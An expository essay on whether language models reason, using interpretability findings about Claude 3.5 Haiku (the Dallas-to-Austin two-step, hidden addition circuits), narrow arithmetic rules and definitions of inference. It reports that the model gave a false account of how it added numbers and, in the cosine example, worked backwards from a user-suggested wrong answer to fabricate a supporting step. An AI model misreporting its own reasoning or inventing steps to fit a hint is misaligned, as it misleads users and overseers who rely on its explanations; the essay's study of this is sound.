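Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the clearest example of a hidden step in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A person would think of Texas first and then its capital, but a model might go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two names often appear together in its training text.

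The researchers broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these features made "Austin" the most likely next word.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and put in California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they put in Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta". The sentence still mentioned Dallas, so a simple link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers. The model must have been finding the capital of whichever state the features stood for.

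The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which worked alongside the route through Texas. So the model used both an association and an intermediate step to reach the same answer. People who argue over whether a model reasons or matches patterns usually assume that it can't do both.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One part of the network estimated the total. Another part used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the total must be 95 because no other number in that range ends in 5.

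When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's writing, and its own method separately, through training to predict text. The explanation was false, but the model had still added the numbers, using intermediate results that supported the total but were different from the ones it described.

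Some of the same features were active in texts that didn't look like sums. In one, a list of references, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a scientific journal came out. The first volume had appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, and the features for adding a 6 and a 9 helped to produce the final 5 of 1995. Merely having memorised "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain why the model used these features in a list of references.

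In another test, the model made up a step to fit an answer it had been given. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and told it that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The right answer is 3. The model can't calculate such a cosine unaided, but it wrote down a value of 0.8, multiplied it by five and got 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8. Someone reading only the text might have thought it had made an honest mistake about the cosine.

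The model had to reason a little to do this, since it divided 4 by 5 to find what the cosine would need to be. But it used that reasoning to justify the suggested answer, and the reasoning gave no evidence that the answer was correct.

### Many narrow rules

Other research suggests that arithmetic in language models can be even less like the school method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined several models with public weights and found many units that each followed a narrow rule, but no single general procedure for adding or subtracting. When a model had to subtract 68 from 226, for instance, one unit might make any answer between 150 and 180 more likely, while others did the same for answers with some other property. No one rule gave the answer, but enough of them together usually produced 158. When the researchers disabled the units whose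 rules applied to a particular sum, the model got that sum wrong much more often.

This looks like what Kambhampati suspects, a model that succeeds without learning the general method. The school method works for numbers of any length, but rules about ranges and last digits work only for the numbers they cover. A model that relies on such rules should therefore do worse on larger or less common numbers, even when it has done perfectly on small ones.

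A system that uses many narrow rules can still be doing more than recalling memorized answers. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and a few hundred rules that each apply to thousands of them take up far less room than a table of answers. People use rules of this kind too. If somebody tells you that 38 times 7 is 265, you can reject it because an even number times any whole number is even. That inference is valid, although it uses only a small part of the arithmetic.

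### From one traced answer to a general ability

The Dallas experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out an intermediate result on one prompt and used it. The swaps with other states suggest that the second step works for states in general. Neither result shows how many steps the model could take in a row, or whether it could decide which steps a harder problem needs.

Researchers could try to infer a general ability from particular answers by tracing a random sample. If they traced 20 randomly chosen two-step questions and found a real intermediate step every time, they could be 95 percent confident that the model takes such a step on at least 86 percent of such questions, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those may well be the prompts on which the model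 works most neatly, so the published examples are not a random sample.

Long solutions are also harder to inspect. A person needed hours to understand the activity behind one short prompt, and a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens on a single problem, each produced by a separate pass through the network. The most detailed evidence so far is about short answers to easy questions. To study long solutions, researchers mostly rely on cruder tests, such as changing a written step and seeing what happens.

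### Why the definition still matters

People could know exactly how a model got an answer and still disagree about whether it had reasoned. Højer argues that language models don't reason, partly because you can describe any of them as a *Markov kernel*, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. On his view, what looks like logic in a model's output is only a statistical regularity in this rule, and training doesn't guarantee that the regularity will hold.

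He is right that there is no guarantee. But the rule specifies only which outputs follow which texts, not how the network gets from one to the other. A model that gets from Dallas to Austin by first identifying Texas could give exactly the same probabilities as one that goes straight from Dallas to Austin, so the rule can't show that a model lacks intermediate steps.

The Dallas example fits the loose definition of reasoning. It doesn't clearly fit the procedural definition that Nwadike and colleagues use, because going from a city to a state to a capital takes the same two steps whichever city you start with. If the tiny model that solved 3SUM with dots added up every pair at once, it fails their definition more clearly, because no step depended on the result of an earlier search. A reasoning model that backtracks from a wrong step and tries something else fits the definition much better,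 if changing its written steps would change its answer.

Philosophers who define reasoning as inference would divide the cases differently. Swapping Texas for California tests almost exactly the causal dependence that the less demanding definitions require, so it is some of the best evidence yet that a language model can infer in that sense. Boghossian would also ask whether the model took the fact about Texas to support its answer, which an experiment on causes can't settle. Recordings from a human brain couldn't settle it for a person either, but we still credit people with inference.
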